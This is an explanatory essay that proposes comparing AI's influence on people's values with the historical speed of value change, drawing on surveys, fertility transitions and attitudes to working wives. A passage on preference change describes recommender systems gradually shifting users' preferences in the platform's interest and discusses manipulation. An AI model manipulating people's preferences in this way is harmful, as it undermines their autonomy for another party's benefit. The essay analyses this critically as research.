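# The historical speed of value change as a yardstick for AI's influence on what people value

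## Why measure AI's influence on values against the past?

People's values change from one generation to the next, and new technology has often contributed. Over the last two centuries, as factory work, cheap newspapers, radio, television and contraception spread, people in many countries began to have smaller families, became less religious, and changed their views on sex and women's paid work. Researchers can use birth registers and repeated opinion surveys to work out how fast many of these changes happened. The historical speed of value change is how far a population's views moved divided by how long that took.

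Artificial intelligence is likely to join the technologies that have changed people's moral beliefs. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) sorts the ways technology alters these beliefs into three domains: how people make morally loaded decisions, how they relate to others, and how they perceive a situation. A chatbot that helps someone decide whether to move a parent into a care home could affect all three. The usual historical example is the contraceptive pill, which some scholars credit with more permissive views of sex outside marriage. How much the pill itself changed those views is uncertain, and *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, a study of four episodes of radical moral change, notes that scholars have not rigorously investigated what technology contributes to such episodes.

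If major technologies regularly change values, the bare fact that AI changes them cannot be the alarm. An alarm of that kind would have gone off for the printing press. Something about the change has to mark it out, and speed is a candidate because the past offers figures to set it against. The proposal runs in four steps:

1. Measure how fast values moved in the past, wherever the records are good enough.
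2. Measure how far AI systems move people's values, compared with similar people who did not use them.
3. Express both in the same unit and compare them.
4. Treat an AI-driven speed above the historical range as a warning, and look into what is producing it.

Demographers and survey researchers have studied how fast values changed in the past, and experimental psychologists and computer scientists have studied how AI influences them now. Hardly anyone has compared the two. Anyone who does must often calculate rates of change from published percentages, and these are less reliable than rates that researchers set out to measure.

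### Value, attitude, preference shift, induced shift

A value is a view of what matters or what is right that is more general and more stable than an opinion on one policy. One example is a man's belief that grown children owe care to their parents. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgment of a particular thing, as recorded by a survey question, such as the same man's disapproval of the new care home in his town.

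A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or values, whatever the cause. The man's preference shifts if, over five years, an illness, a friend's good experience or an advertisement leads him to want a room in that care home instead of living with his daughter. An induced shift is the part of a preference shift that would not have happened without the influence under study. If 12 in 100 men like him change their minds after discussing old age with a chatbot, and 9 in 100 do so without one, the chatbot induced a shift of 3 percentage points. The other 9 points belong to the baseline, the course preferences would have taken anyway.

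Research on AI and values often lacks such definitions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in. They also report that 53 percent treated values as static, which would leave no speed of change to measure. That last figure is shaky because the annotators agreed only 51 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic, compared with 75 percent on whether it defined values.

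Because values are by definition lasting, a values questionnaire can register a change that is too brief to count as a change of values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas and fill in a standard values questionnaire. Some of them discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed AI-written text. Straight afterwards, the chatbot users gave more weight than the control group to values that serve a person's own interests. By the next task, which everyone did without AI, the difference had shrunk to near zero. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's value hierarchy, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a single judgment, and they found a shift in those priorities.

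### What a speed needs

Measuring how fast a value changes requires a fixed question, a fixed population and a time span. The question has to stay the same because small changes in wording change the answers. More people may approve of "women working" than of "mothers of small children working", so a pollster who switched from one to the other could record a change in values even if nobody had changed their mind. The population has to stay the same too, because the rate for all adults in a country is a poor guide to the rate for its students, who may be the ones using chatbots.

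The common unit is points per year, the change in the percentage of a population giving an answer, divided by the years it took:

speed = (later percentage − earlier percentage) ÷ years between

If 70 percent of a country's adults agree with a statement in 1990 and 50 percent agree in 2010, agreement fell by 20 points in 20 years, an average of 1 point per year. Agreement may have held steady for 15 years and then fallen by 4 points per year for five, but someone with only the first and last readings could not tell. The speed also reflects only net change. If a tenth of the population moves from yes to no while another tenth moves from no to yes, the speed is zero, although a fifth of the people have changed their minds.

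Measuring value change per year suits surveys better than experiments. A chatbot experiment measures the difference between two groups after, for example, ten minutes or two weeks. Dividing that difference by such a small fraction of a year gives a very high speed, which may be meaningless if the effect has gone by the next day.

### Surveys and birth records

Most figures on values across many countries come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. Its interviewers ask representative national samples a standardized set of questions about religion, family, work, gender equality, tolerance of minorities and other topics, and repeat many of them in later rounds. The survey has covered more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The latest complete round closed in 2024, and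 an eighth has been under way since January of that year. European Values Study's *new dataset versions* describes a joint file with a sister survey in Europe for 2017 to 2022, covering 102 surveys in 92 countries and regions and more than 156,000 respondents.

The survey's strength is that it repeats the same questions over time. It has the weaknesses of all sampling and a few of its own. Its sampling rules, as listed in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, allow quota samples in some countries, where interviewers recruit set numbers of people by age or sex instead of selecting them at random. The rules also describe non-response as a growing concern.

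Chance error limits what the survey can detect. The joint file averages about 1,500 people per national survey. For a question that splits a country in half, the difference between two random samples of that size has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way. This textbook calculation is optimistic, because real samples are less efficient than simple random ones. Over ten years, the margin is about a third of a point per year. Over a single year it is 3.5 points, more than enough to hide a fast change or make one appear where there was none. National surveys of this size are therefore much better at measuring change over decades than over months, which is a problem when the technology of interest is a few years old.

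The survey also usually can't show who changed. Each round interviews different people, so a shift in the national average may come from living people changing their minds or from cohort replacement, as older people die and younger ones with other values reach adulthood. The Netherlands is a partial exception, because Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a Dutch panel that makes it possible to compare the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. European Values Study's *Survey 2026* keeps the long-running questions and renews other parts of the questionnaire, but the speed of change on a question first asked in 2026 can't be measured until the question is asked again.

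By 1981 industrialization was long over in Western Europe, and most living rooms there had a television. For much earlier periods, the main evidence is birth records, which churches and later governments kept long before anyone ran an opinion poll. From these records and population counts, demographers calculate the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. Where registration was good, birth records cover nearly everyone. They also show what people did, so historians don't have to worry that respondents were telling an interviewer what sounded respectable.

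Birth records cannot show why people had fewer children. A couple with two children in 1900 may have wanted fewer than their parents did, or wanted as many but married later, or known of a way to prevent births that their parents did not. *World Values Survey*, a University of Michigan page from the Center for Political Studies, lists fertility among the things that people's values affect, but family size also depends on wages, housing and how many infants survive. A fall in births is therefore only indirect evidence of a change in values, and it is measured in children per woman, which cannot be converted into points per year without further assumptions.

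### Why impressions of the past will not do

This measurement would be unnecessary if people remembered how fast things used to change. In a 2022 paper, Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana tested whether they do, and Mastroianni describes the work in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. They first asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed over the past 50 years. They then looked for polls on those topics that had asked nationally representative samples the same or nearly the same question at least ten years apart, and ended up with 51 questions. Finally, each person in a representative sample of 943 Americans estimated how people had answered 20 randomly chosen questions at the earliest and latest dates.

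On 49 of the 51 questions, participants' average estimate of the change in attitudes differed from the actual change by more than chance would explain. Random errors would have cancelled out in the average, so these errors were systematic. Participants overestimated the change on 57 percent of the questions, underestimated it on 20 percent, and got the direction wrong on another 20 percent, which included cases where they saw change that hadn't happened or missed change that had. For instance, they thought support for a ban on handguns had risen since 1987, although it had fallen. Older people, who had lived through more of the period, did no better than younger ones. A follow-up study suggested that people share a stereotype of the past as very conservative, since they exaggerated shifts in the liberal direction most.

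One of the underestimated changes was the fall in Americans' opposition to a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. In 1990, between 40 and 50 percent said they would oppose it. By the time of the 2022 paper, the share was in single digits. That is a fall of more than 30 points in about three decades, which works out to roughly 1 point per year at the least.

In 2025, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling replied in *The accuracy of gist* that Mastroianni and Dana had expected ordinary people to be as precise as pollsters and had therefore missed what they do know. They reanalysed the 2022 data together with two other American datasets, 2,236 participants in all, and compared perceived change with actual change in points per decade. The correlation was 0.71 or 0.72 in each dataset, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relation and 0 no linear relation. Among participants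 who thought an opinion had changed, 70 percent on average got the direction right, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. More than nine in ten participants generally gave larger estimates for the opinions that had changed more.

The two findings are compatible. A correlation takes no account of scale, so someone who believed that every change had been twice as large as it was would still score a perfect 1. The public may therefore know which opinions moved, and roughly which moved most, while being badly wrong about how far. A yardstick for AI's influence depends on how far they moved. Vartanova and colleagues also found that people tend to underestimate the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for same-sex marriage, which set the top of the historical range. A person working from memory would probably put the top too low, and might then call an effect of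 AI unprecedented when equally fast changes had happened before.

AI can also change people's impressions of the past, which makes those impressions a poor standard for measuring its influence. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied the common belief that people used to be more moral than they are now, which repeated surveys do not support. In their experiment, 240 participants talked with either a language model trained only on text from before 1930 or a current one, and tried to predict its moral judgments. The belief in moral decline weakened more among those who talked with the pre-1930 model, though the cause is uncertain because the two models also differ in size and fluency. The change made participants' beliefs more accurate, but a standard that can shift during a conversation with a chatbot is still of little use for judging chatbots'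 effects. Old poll results and birth registers are more useful for this purpose because such conversations cannot change them.

### Speed and legitimacy

Even if measurements showed that AI changes some value faster than anything else on record, that wouldn't settle whether the change is wrong. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation of preferences. It defines "preference" broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, so the distinction covers a taste in songs as well as a view of marriage.

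Franklin and colleagues offer two considerations for telling the terms apart, rather than a short definition of each. The first is the person's meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. Someone with sexist instincts may wish to be rid of them, and an influence that weakens them brings about a change that person wanted. The second is the person's "preference-change preferences", which concern the method by which their preferences change. The paper draws on an account of autonomy in which subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot understand, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, but a bad method can spoil a change that the person would otherwise have welcomed.

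Neither consideration involves time. A shopper who reads that children made her favourite shoes may stop wanting them within the hour because she has learned something. Franklin and colleagues also describe how a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article, can use a user's behaviour to gradually change what the user likes, in the interest of the platform. That change could take years and never approach the fastest shifts in history, so an alarm based on speed would miss it. Meta-preferences are an imperfect safeguard here as well, because a long enough influence might change those too, and the user would then approve of the result.

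Some value changes are hard to judge by any test. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preference change that comes from learning, where the later preferences are better informed, from genuine value change, where the later preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Keeping AI systems from causing bad value changes of the second kind requires deciding which ones are legitimate, and measuring how fast values change can't settle that.

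*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI design, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor hold back legitimate change. A limit on the speed of change, applied regardless of its cause, could hold back legitimate change. If some authority had kept American opinion from moving faster than half a point per year after 1990, opposition to interracial marriage in the family would have taken about six decades to fall as far as it did in three.

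## How fast did childbearing and family life change with industrialization?

At the birth rates of 1800, a white American woman would have had about seven children, and at those of 1900 between three and four, according to Guinnane's *The Historical Fertility Transition* (2010). Almost every country has since gone through a fertility transition, a lasting fall from high to low birth rates. Registers and censuses make this one of the best-recorded changes in private life. It happened about ten times faster in some countries than in others, but it is less clear how much of the speed was due to changing values.

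### Dating a fertility transition

Birth rates wobble from year to year, so the start of a lasting fall is a matter of judgment. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, replace that judgment with a fitted curve. They use the crude birth rate, the number of births per year for every 1,000 people, because records of it cover 186 countries and reach back more than 250 years. They assume that each country's rate hovers around a high plateau, falls in a straight line, and then hovers around a low plateau. During the fall, the fitted rate in a given year is:

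fitted rate = high plateau − (high plateau − low plateau) × (years since the start ÷ length of the fall)

For each possible pair of start and end dates, they calculate the plateau heights that bring the curve closest to the data, then keep the pair with the best fit. Where the records begin too late or the fall is unfinished, they fit only the stages the data cover.

The table gives five of their results. Its last column multiplies the yearly fall by the number of years.

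| Country | Fitted fall | Years | Fall per year, births per 1,000 people | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1884–1939 | 55 | 0.36 | about 20 |
| Denmark | 1886–1983 | 97 | 0.20 | about 19 |
| Brazil | 1956–2010 | 54 | 0.58 | about 31 |
| Turkey | 1959–2009 | 50 | 0.61 | about 31 |
| Ethiopia | from 1994, unfinished in 2022 | 28 so far | 0.69 | about 19 so far |

Birth rates fell over almost the same length of time in Britain and Brazil, but Brazil's fell 1.5 times as much. The declines in Britain and Denmark began two years apart and were about the same size, but Denmark's took 42 years longer. Duration is therefore a poor measure of speed without the size of the fall, and the pace varied even among Europe's early industrial countries.

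Later transitions have been much shorter on average. Completed transitions that began before 1870 lasted more than 150 years. The average was about 90 years for those that began between 1870 and 1900, 85 for 1900 to 1930, 50 for 1930 to 1960, 35 for 1960 to 1990, and 10 for those that began after 1990. The last figure is misleading because it excludes slower transitions that had not finished by the early 2020s.

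To include unfinished transitions, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner also calculate how long each country would take to lose 20 births per 1,000 people at its fitted yearly fall. At the rates in the table, that is about 100 years for Denmark, 56 for Britain and 29 for Ethiopia. Later transitions are faster on this measure too. Across 128 countries, starting one year later went with a yearly fall that was steeper by 0.003 births per 1,000 people. Over the 110 years between the British and Ethiopian starting dates, that adds up to 0.33, the same as the difference between the two countries' rates. A country's income at the start made no significant difference to how fast its birth rate fell.

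### From six children to three

Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* measures the speed of fertility decline by counting the years the total fertility rate took to fall from above six children per woman to below three. The United Kingdom took 95 years and the United States 82, while China took 11 and Iran 10. A drop of three children over those spans averages about 0.03 children per woman per year in the United Kingdom and 0.3 in Iran.

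Britain's transition thus lasted either 55 or 95 years, depending on the source. Part of the gap arises because the sources define the start and end differently. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner start when the birth rate leaves its plateau, however high that is, and stop when the rate levels off. Our World in Data starts when fertility drops below six children per woman and stops when it reaches three, regardless of what happens before or after. Most of the British fall it measures happened in the nineteenth century, so that fall must have begun decades before 1884, while the crude birth rate was still on its fitted plateau. In Iran, these thresholds make the transition look shorter because they leave out the further fall from three children to two.

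The crude birth rate, unlike the total fertility rate, also depends on the share of the population who are women of childbearing age. Guinnane shows the effect in England and Wales between 1871 and 1911, when the population grew by about 60 percent but the number of women aged 15 to 44 grew by 77 percent. If women of each age had kept having children at the old rate, the crude birth rate would have risen by 11 percent. It fell instead, so its decline understates how much behaviour changed. The total fertility rate measures behaviour better, but the records needed to calculate it rarely go back as far.

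### The trial of 1877

A straight line fitted through half a century of data can also hide a sudden change. In England and Wales the birth rate reached 36.3 per 1,000 people in 1876 and had dropped nearly 34 percent by 1914, according to figures from the historian Richard Soloway in *The National Birth-rate Commission*. That averages about 0.3 births per 1,000 a year, close to the fitted rate for Great Britain. But *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) shows that births began to fall sharply in 1877 in every region at once, in both towns and the countryside. Wages, schooling and factory work seldom change everywhere in the same year, so Beach and Hanlon looked for an event that could explain the timing and settled on an obscenity trial.

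The trial concerned *The Fruits of Philosophy*, which the American doctor Charles Knowlton had written in 1832. It defended a couple's right to limit the size of their family and described rudimentary methods of contraception. It had sold about 700 copies a year in England, unchallenged, for over 40 years. Then a Bristol bookseller allegedly added obscene pictures, and the authorities prosecuted him and the publisher. Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, two campaigners for secularism, saw a chance to test the censorship laws. They published a new edition and told the police when and where they would sell it. It sold around 125,000 copies in three months, according to The Freethinker (2022), a secularist magazine.

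The first hearing, in April 1877, reportedly drew a crowd of 20,000. At the five-day main trial in June, the Solicitor General argued that preventing conception was against the law of God and man. Bradlaugh and Besant replied that smaller families would relieve poverty. The jury found them guilty, and the court fined them £200 each and sentenced them to six months in prison, but they had the verdict overturned on a technicality in 1878. Beach and Hanlon found almost no newspaper articles about the book before April 1877 and hundreds that year. The papers argued over whether married couples had a moral right to decide how many children to have, but did not describe contraception, so the trial is an unusually direct test of whether a change in moral views can lower births.

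Beach and Hanlon first compared Canadians of British origin with other Canadians. A change in the economy or the law should affect people in the same place whatever their ancestry, while news from Britain should mostly reach people with British ties. Canada had no national birth register, so they inferred births from children's ages in the census. After 1877, births in a county of wholly British origin would have fallen by 12 to 13 percent relative to a county of wholly French origin. Among women in the same county, those of British origin had about 5 fewer births a year per 1,000 women than the others, a relative fall of 4 percent. English-language Canadian papers covered the trial, but Beach and Hanlon found no reports of it in the French-language press.

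After 1877, married women in the United States whose parents had both come from Britain had 2.5 to 3.1 fewer births per 1,000 women a year than married daughters of other European immigrants. In South Africa's Cape Colony, births fell more in districts where more of the white population was of British rather than Dutch origin. The South African evidence is the weakest of the three because it rests on only two censuses, from 1875 and 1891, and the result depends on how much weight the larger districts receive.

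These comparisons suggest that something spread along cultural lines, but they do not show that it was the trial. To test that, Beach and Hanlon compared local newspaper openings across 98 districts in England and Wales, excluding London. In some, a paper had opened between 1875 and 1877, in time to cover the trial; in the others, one opened between 1878 and 1880. The districts with earlier openings had about ten more articles on the trial in the surviving archive. They also had 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age, after adjustment for local conditions such as literacy, mortality and the marriage rate. When Beach and Hanlon repeated the comparison around other years between 1872 and 1882, newspaper openings made a difference only around 1877 and 1878.

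The test assumes that the exact year a newspaper opened had nothing to do with other causes of falling births, which no one can check. Districts with early openings already had more newspapers than the others, which raises some doubt, although Beach and Hanlon adjust for it. By 1883 to 1887, chance could explain the remaining difference between the districts. Beach and Hanlon suggest that the new attitudes had reached the other districts by then, but a fading effect would look similar. Fewer marriages also account for up to 30 to 40 percent of the estimated effect, so part of it may not reflect decisions by married couples.

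There is a larger gap between 2.7 births per 1,000 women and the national decline. The test measures what one more local paper added in places where many people would have heard about the trial anyway. It cannot show how far births would have fallen without a trial, and another event might have had the same effect a few years later. Beach and Hanlon think the trial worked alongside other causes, because couples already had economic reasons to want fewer children and Victorian morality held them back. If they are right, births fell suddenly because a norm collapsed after years of growing pressure, and we can infer little from the speed of the fall about how long that pressure took to build.

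### How the decline spread across Europe

The European Fertility Project, which researchers at Princeton University ran in the 1960s and 1970s, provides the widest evidence on whether smaller families spread as an idea. The researchers gathered records for 775 regions in 25 countries and measured births within marriage. Their index divides the births to married women by the number those women would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a religious community that does not limit births. They dated the start of a region's decline to the first 10 percent fall in this index. For a region that started at 0.70, or 70 percent of the Hutterite level, that meant a fall to below 0.63.

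*Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) restates and extends the Project's main finding. Births within marriage fell first in French-speaking areas, and elsewhere the change tended to arrive later the further the local language was from French. The clearest evidence comes from Belgium, where one of the Project's researchers matched 70 French-speaking villages with Dutch-speaking neighbours in similar economic conditions. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the pairs, on average 20 years earlier. French-speaking Liège began its transition around 1875 and Dutch-speaking Bruges around 1905, although about 60 percent of people could read in both. In Brittany, a part of France that had its own language, two districts did not record a 10 percent fall until 1905.

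Families shrank first in France, even though Britain industrialized first, which is hard to reconcile with the view that industrialization was the main cause. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, attributes the early French decline to secularization and dates it to before the Revolution of 1789, more than a century ahead of any other country. Guinnane's dates make the lead look shorter, since American birth rates were already falling rapidly in the early nineteenth century. If Blanc is right about the cause, the French changed their views of religious duty before they had smaller families, so the fall in French births was a late sign of a change in values.

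The Project also concluded that social and economic conditions had little to do with the decline. Brown and Guinnane (2007), in *Regions and time in the European fertility transition*, attribute that conclusion to flaws in the Project's statistical methods. The Project's dates are also uncertain, because a regional average barely moves when only a tenth of couples begin to limit their families. Guinnane cites a study of 14 German villages. In five of them, couples who married between 1800 and 1824 were already limiting births to a significant degree. The transition may therefore have started earlier than the Project's dates imply and spread more slowly between households.

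The claim about language has held up better. Spolaore and Wacziarg adjusted for education, infant mortality, urbanization and distance from coal deposits, and birth rates still began to fall later in regions whose languages were further from French. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find a similar pattern worldwide. Income per person alone barely predicts when a country's birth rate starts to fall, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding the number of countries where the fall has already started raises the score to 0.36. Countries close in both distance and language matter most, but they also share trade, religion and much else that could explain the pattern.

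### Marriage, divorce and births outside marriage

Marriage changed far less during industrialization than childbearing did. Before 1790, women in north-western Europe first married at about 25 to 27 on average, according to estimates that Our World in Data reproduces, and 10 to 14 percent never married in the places where that share is known. Guinnane's figures show that between 1871 and 1911, at the height of industrial growth, the average age at marriage rose by 1.2 years for English men, to 27.6, and fell by nearly a year for German men, to 27.9. Over the same 40 years, the share of English women still single at ages 25 to 29 rose from 37 to 44 percent, or less than 0.2 points per year.

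Births outside marriage stayed rare for even longer. In most of Europe they seldom made up more than 5 percent of births before the fertility transition, and the share was still below 10 percent in the mid-twentieth century. The large rise came after 1970, generations after industrialization, as religion weakened and more women earned their own living. In England and Wales the share went from about 8 percent in 1971 to about 51 percent in 2021, an average of nearly 0.9 points per year. Family life in the same country can therefore change slowly during industrialization and quickly a century later.

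Divorce also rose quickly in the same period, from 2.2 per 1,000 people in the United States in 1960 to 5.3 in 1981. But during those years many states stopped requiring proof that a husband or wife was at fault, which could have increased divorces even if nobody's view of marriage had changed. Surveys of what people thought about divorce and sex can distinguish changes in values from the effects of changes in the law.

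### What a fall in births reveals about values

Spolaore and Wacziarg offer a simple model that shows why births are such indirect evidence. A couple chooses the number of children, *f*, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

*b* × *f* − (*c* ÷ 2) × *f*² − *σ* × (*n* − *f*)

Here *b* is what each child is worth to the parents, *c* sets how quickly the cost of raising children mounts, and *n* is the number they would have if they did nothing to prevent births. The last term is a penalty, *σ*, for each birth they avoid. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of children, as long as it is no greater than *n*:

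*f* = (*b* + *σ*) ÷ *c*

Suppose *b* is 6, *c* is 2 and *σ* is 6, so the couple has six children. If the penalty disappears, they have three. If the penalty stays but *c* doubles to 4, because schooling has become expensive or the mother could be earning a wage, they also have three, and the birth register would be the same.

Even a fall in the penalty does not necessarily show a change in values, because *σ* covers both not knowing how to prevent births and disapproval of doing so, and only the disapproval is a matter of values. New contraceptives cannot explain the early decline in nineteenth-century Europe, because methods changed little. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence, which were in principle open to everyone. Knowledge of these methods might still have spread, since the pamphlets that sold so well after the 1877 trial described methods, even if the newspapers did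 not.

Falling child mortality can also lower births without any change in what parents want. Vogl (2026) calculates in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* that if life expectancy doubles, births per woman must fall by about 47 percent, for example from six to 3.2, for the population to keep growing at the same rate. Parents who wanted as many grown children as their own parents had could therefore have nearly halved their number of births. Vogl reports that researchers now broadly agree that falling child mortality reduced the number of births but not the number of surviving children. It therefore can't explain why a couple would raise two children when their grandparents raised four.

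Vogl finds less disagreement about the other causes than there was 50 years ago. New ways of thinking about children affected when births fell, but these ideas spread after technology and the economy had changed what children cost and contributed. Access to modern contraception helped couples have the number of children they wanted, but did not by itself lower a population's birth rate. Programmes that also persuaded people to use it may have done more. If this account is right, changing values explain part of how fast births fell, but seldom all of it.

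Iran shows how hard it is to isolate the part of a fertility decline caused by changing values, even when the decline is recent and steep. In *Revisiting Iran's Fertility Transition*, a doctoral dissertation, Farshchi puts the total fertility rate at 6.5 in 1982 and 2.1 in 2000, a fall of about 0.24 children per woman per year. The state was promoting and rewarding larger families during the 1980s, so on this account government policy did not start the decline. Farshchi also rejects the usual explanation, that Iran was modernizing, and argues instead that the economic and social downturn after the revolution made it harder for young people to start families. A "survival culture" then developed, cynical about life and opposed to having children. On this account, hardship changed people's values, but it would have lowered births to some extent even if their values had stayed the same.

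Estimates of the timing differ, which matters to this argument. *Rapid fertility decline in Iran* (2008) puts the rate at 7 children per woman in 1986, higher than Farshchi's figure for 1982, and at 2 in 2000. That would make the fall later and faster, at about 0.36 children per woman per year, and less of it would have happened in the years when Farshchi says the state was encouraging births. The same study attributes 61 percent of the gap between Iranian fertility in 2000 and the highest biologically plausible level to contraception, and another 31 percent to marriage patterns. This explains how Iranians kept their families small, but not why they wanted to. Schooling may be part of the reason. According to Our World in Data, Iranian women averaged a third of a year of it in 1950 and nine years by 2020.

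State pressure is the obvious alternative to changing values as an explanation for China's fall in fertility. The total fertility rate was just over six in the early 1950s and had reached about three by the second half of the 1970s. Most of this fall came before the one-child policy, but throughout the 1970s the government was already campaigning for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The eleven-year fall from six children to three is therefore a poor guide to how fast couples' own wishes changed, because some of them were doing what officials demanded.

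Birth rates can also fall to low levels without coercion. Our World in Data quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility had fallen to 1.7 children per woman when China's was 1.9. Sen credits public discussion and new values, helped by high literacy among women, and stresses that there was no coercion. China's government gave up the one-child limit in the mid-2010s and later began to encourage larger families, yet Fernández-Villaverde and Guner report that the total fertility rate fell from 1.69 in 2010 to 1.00 in 2023. Couples may have wanted fewer children or been unable to afford more.

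## How fast did attitudes to work and to women's employment change?

Birth registers don't record people's reasons, but since 1936 pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether married women should hold jobs. Approval rose from 18 percent to 88 percent by 2025, an average of 0.8 percentage points per year. More than two-thirds of that rise came in the 27 years after 1945, so the average is a poor guide to the pace of change in most years.

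### Does factory work change the worker?

In *Becoming Modern* (1974), the sociologists Inkeles and Smith used interviews with some 6,000 young men in Argentina, Chile, India, Israel, Nigeria and East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) to test whether factory work changes values. They scored the answers on a scale of "overall modernity", which gave credit for traits such as openness to new experience, planning ahead and a belief that people can control their circumstances. They compared farmers with factory workers, and new factory workers with those who had been there for years. Men who had worked in a factory longer scored higher, though a year of factory work was associated with a smaller gain than a year of school. These gains are points on an index, so they can't be converted into percentage points per year.

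The yearly gain also comes from comparing different men. Suppose half of all recruits hate working by the clock and quit within a year. Those who stayed ten years would look more modern than the newcomers even if the factory had changed nobody. Inkeles and Smith could check whether new recruits already differed from farmers, but that check could not show whether the men who stayed differed from those who quit.

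Quitting is common in factories of this kind. Workers in an Ethiopian trial of industrial jobs used the jobs as a temporary safety net between other kinds of work, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* (2016).

Aalen, Kotsadam and colleagues (2021), in *Jobs and political participation*, avoided the problem by randomizing job offers at 27 Ethiopian shoe and garment factories that had far more qualified applicants than jobs. Half of the qualified women who lived with a partner received offers, and the researchers questioned both groups several times over about three years. The offers raised employment and earnings but not interest in politics. Women with offers went to fewer community meetings and had less faith in their ability to understand or influence politics. According to Aalen's 2022 texfash article, *Factory Jobs for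 Ethiopian Women Haven’t Translated into Greater Participation in Politics*, the experiment covered 1,498 women and found no effect on their bargaining power or on norms about gender equality.

An ordinary survey might have led to the opposite conclusion, that jobs make women more politically engaged. In Ethiopian data from 2013, Aalen and colleagues found that employed women were more interested in politics than women without jobs and participated more, except in protests.

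The experiment does not refute Inkeles and Smith, who studied men in other countries and measured a wider range of attitudes. The Ethiopian jobs were also harsh. Supervisors shouted at workers and timed their toilet breaks, and unions were active in only two of the 27 factories. Still, random assignment is the stronger design, and the experiment does not support the idea that a few years in any factory will modernize a person's outlook. *Short-Run Welfare Impacts of Factory Jobs* reports another Ethiopian experiment, in which young women came to see factory work as less desirable.

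### Clock time and the working year

One manager in the Ethiopian study complained that women from farming families had "never worked for a clock". English employers made the same complaint two centuries earlier, and the historian E. P. Thompson described their response in a 1967 essay, *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism*. Before the factories, many people worked by the task. A weaver might take Monday off and work late into the night at the end of the week. Factory owners instead paid workers for their time and enforced working hours with bells, clocks and fines, while schools and preachers taught that wasting time was wrong. On Thompson's account, employers taught the first generation of factory workers the importance of time, the second generation campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third, having accepted that time could be bought and sold, went on strike for overtime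 pay.

The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth measured the working year using court records, in which witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place. Between the mid-eighteenth century and 1830, the working year grew longer, largely because people began to work on Mondays and on old religious holidays.

Thompson's evidence shows what employers and moralists demanded, and Voth's shows when people worked, so neither historian measured values directly. A weaver who gave up his free Mondays may have come to see idleness as wrong, but he may also have had more children to feed or wanted money for tea and sugar.

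Surveys on the value of work itself start much later, and not all of them show a move away from tradition. *The Emerging 21st Century American Family* (Smith, 1999) reports results from the General Social Survey, which has polled American adults since 1972. The share who chose hard work as the most important thing for a child to learn rose from 11 percent in 1986 to 18 percent in the 1990s, while the share who chose obedience fell.

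### Approval of working wives since 1936

The record on women's employment is much longer. In 1936 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a wife taking a paid job when her husband could afford to support her. Eighteen percent approved and 72 percent did not. By 1969, 55 percent approved.

The table adds later figures and one from 1945, which Fernández's *Cultural Change as Learning* (2011) gives only as under 20 percent. The 1972 figure comes from Smith, the 1998 figure from Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, and the 2025 figure from YouGov, which polls an online panel. The pollsters did not publish the speeds, which are calculated from these percentages by simple division.

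| Years | Approval, percent | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–1945 | 18 to under 20 | 0.2 at most |
| 1945–1969 | under 20 to 55 | about 1.5 |
| 1969–1972 | 55 to 67 | 4.0 |
| 1972–1998 | 67 to 81 | 0.5 |
| 1998–2025 | 81 to 88 | 0.3 |

The figure of 4 points per year between 1969 and 1972 is the least reliable in the table. The two readings come from different survey organisations, and over so short a time sampling error alone could add or remove more than a point per year. Different organisations can also get different results for the same period. A CNN poll found 86 percent approval in 1993, while the General Social Survey never found more than 83.5 percent in that decade. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives?* (2017) also notes slight variations in question wording before 1972. The figure of 1.5 points per year from 1945 to 1969 is more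 reliable because the total change is much larger than any of these errors.

Even an identically worded question can mean something different to later respondents. George Gallup, the company's founder, warned that the Depression may have lowered approval in 1936, when wives would have been competing with men for scarce jobs. That effect could be large. When the General Social Survey asked in 1977 (*feworkif*) about a married woman holding a job when the number of jobs is limited, only 36 percent of those with an opinion approved, some 30 points fewer than in 1972, when the question didn't mention a shortage. Hard times can't fully explain the low early figures, though, because approval was still under 20 percent in 1945, after several years of wartime demand for labour.

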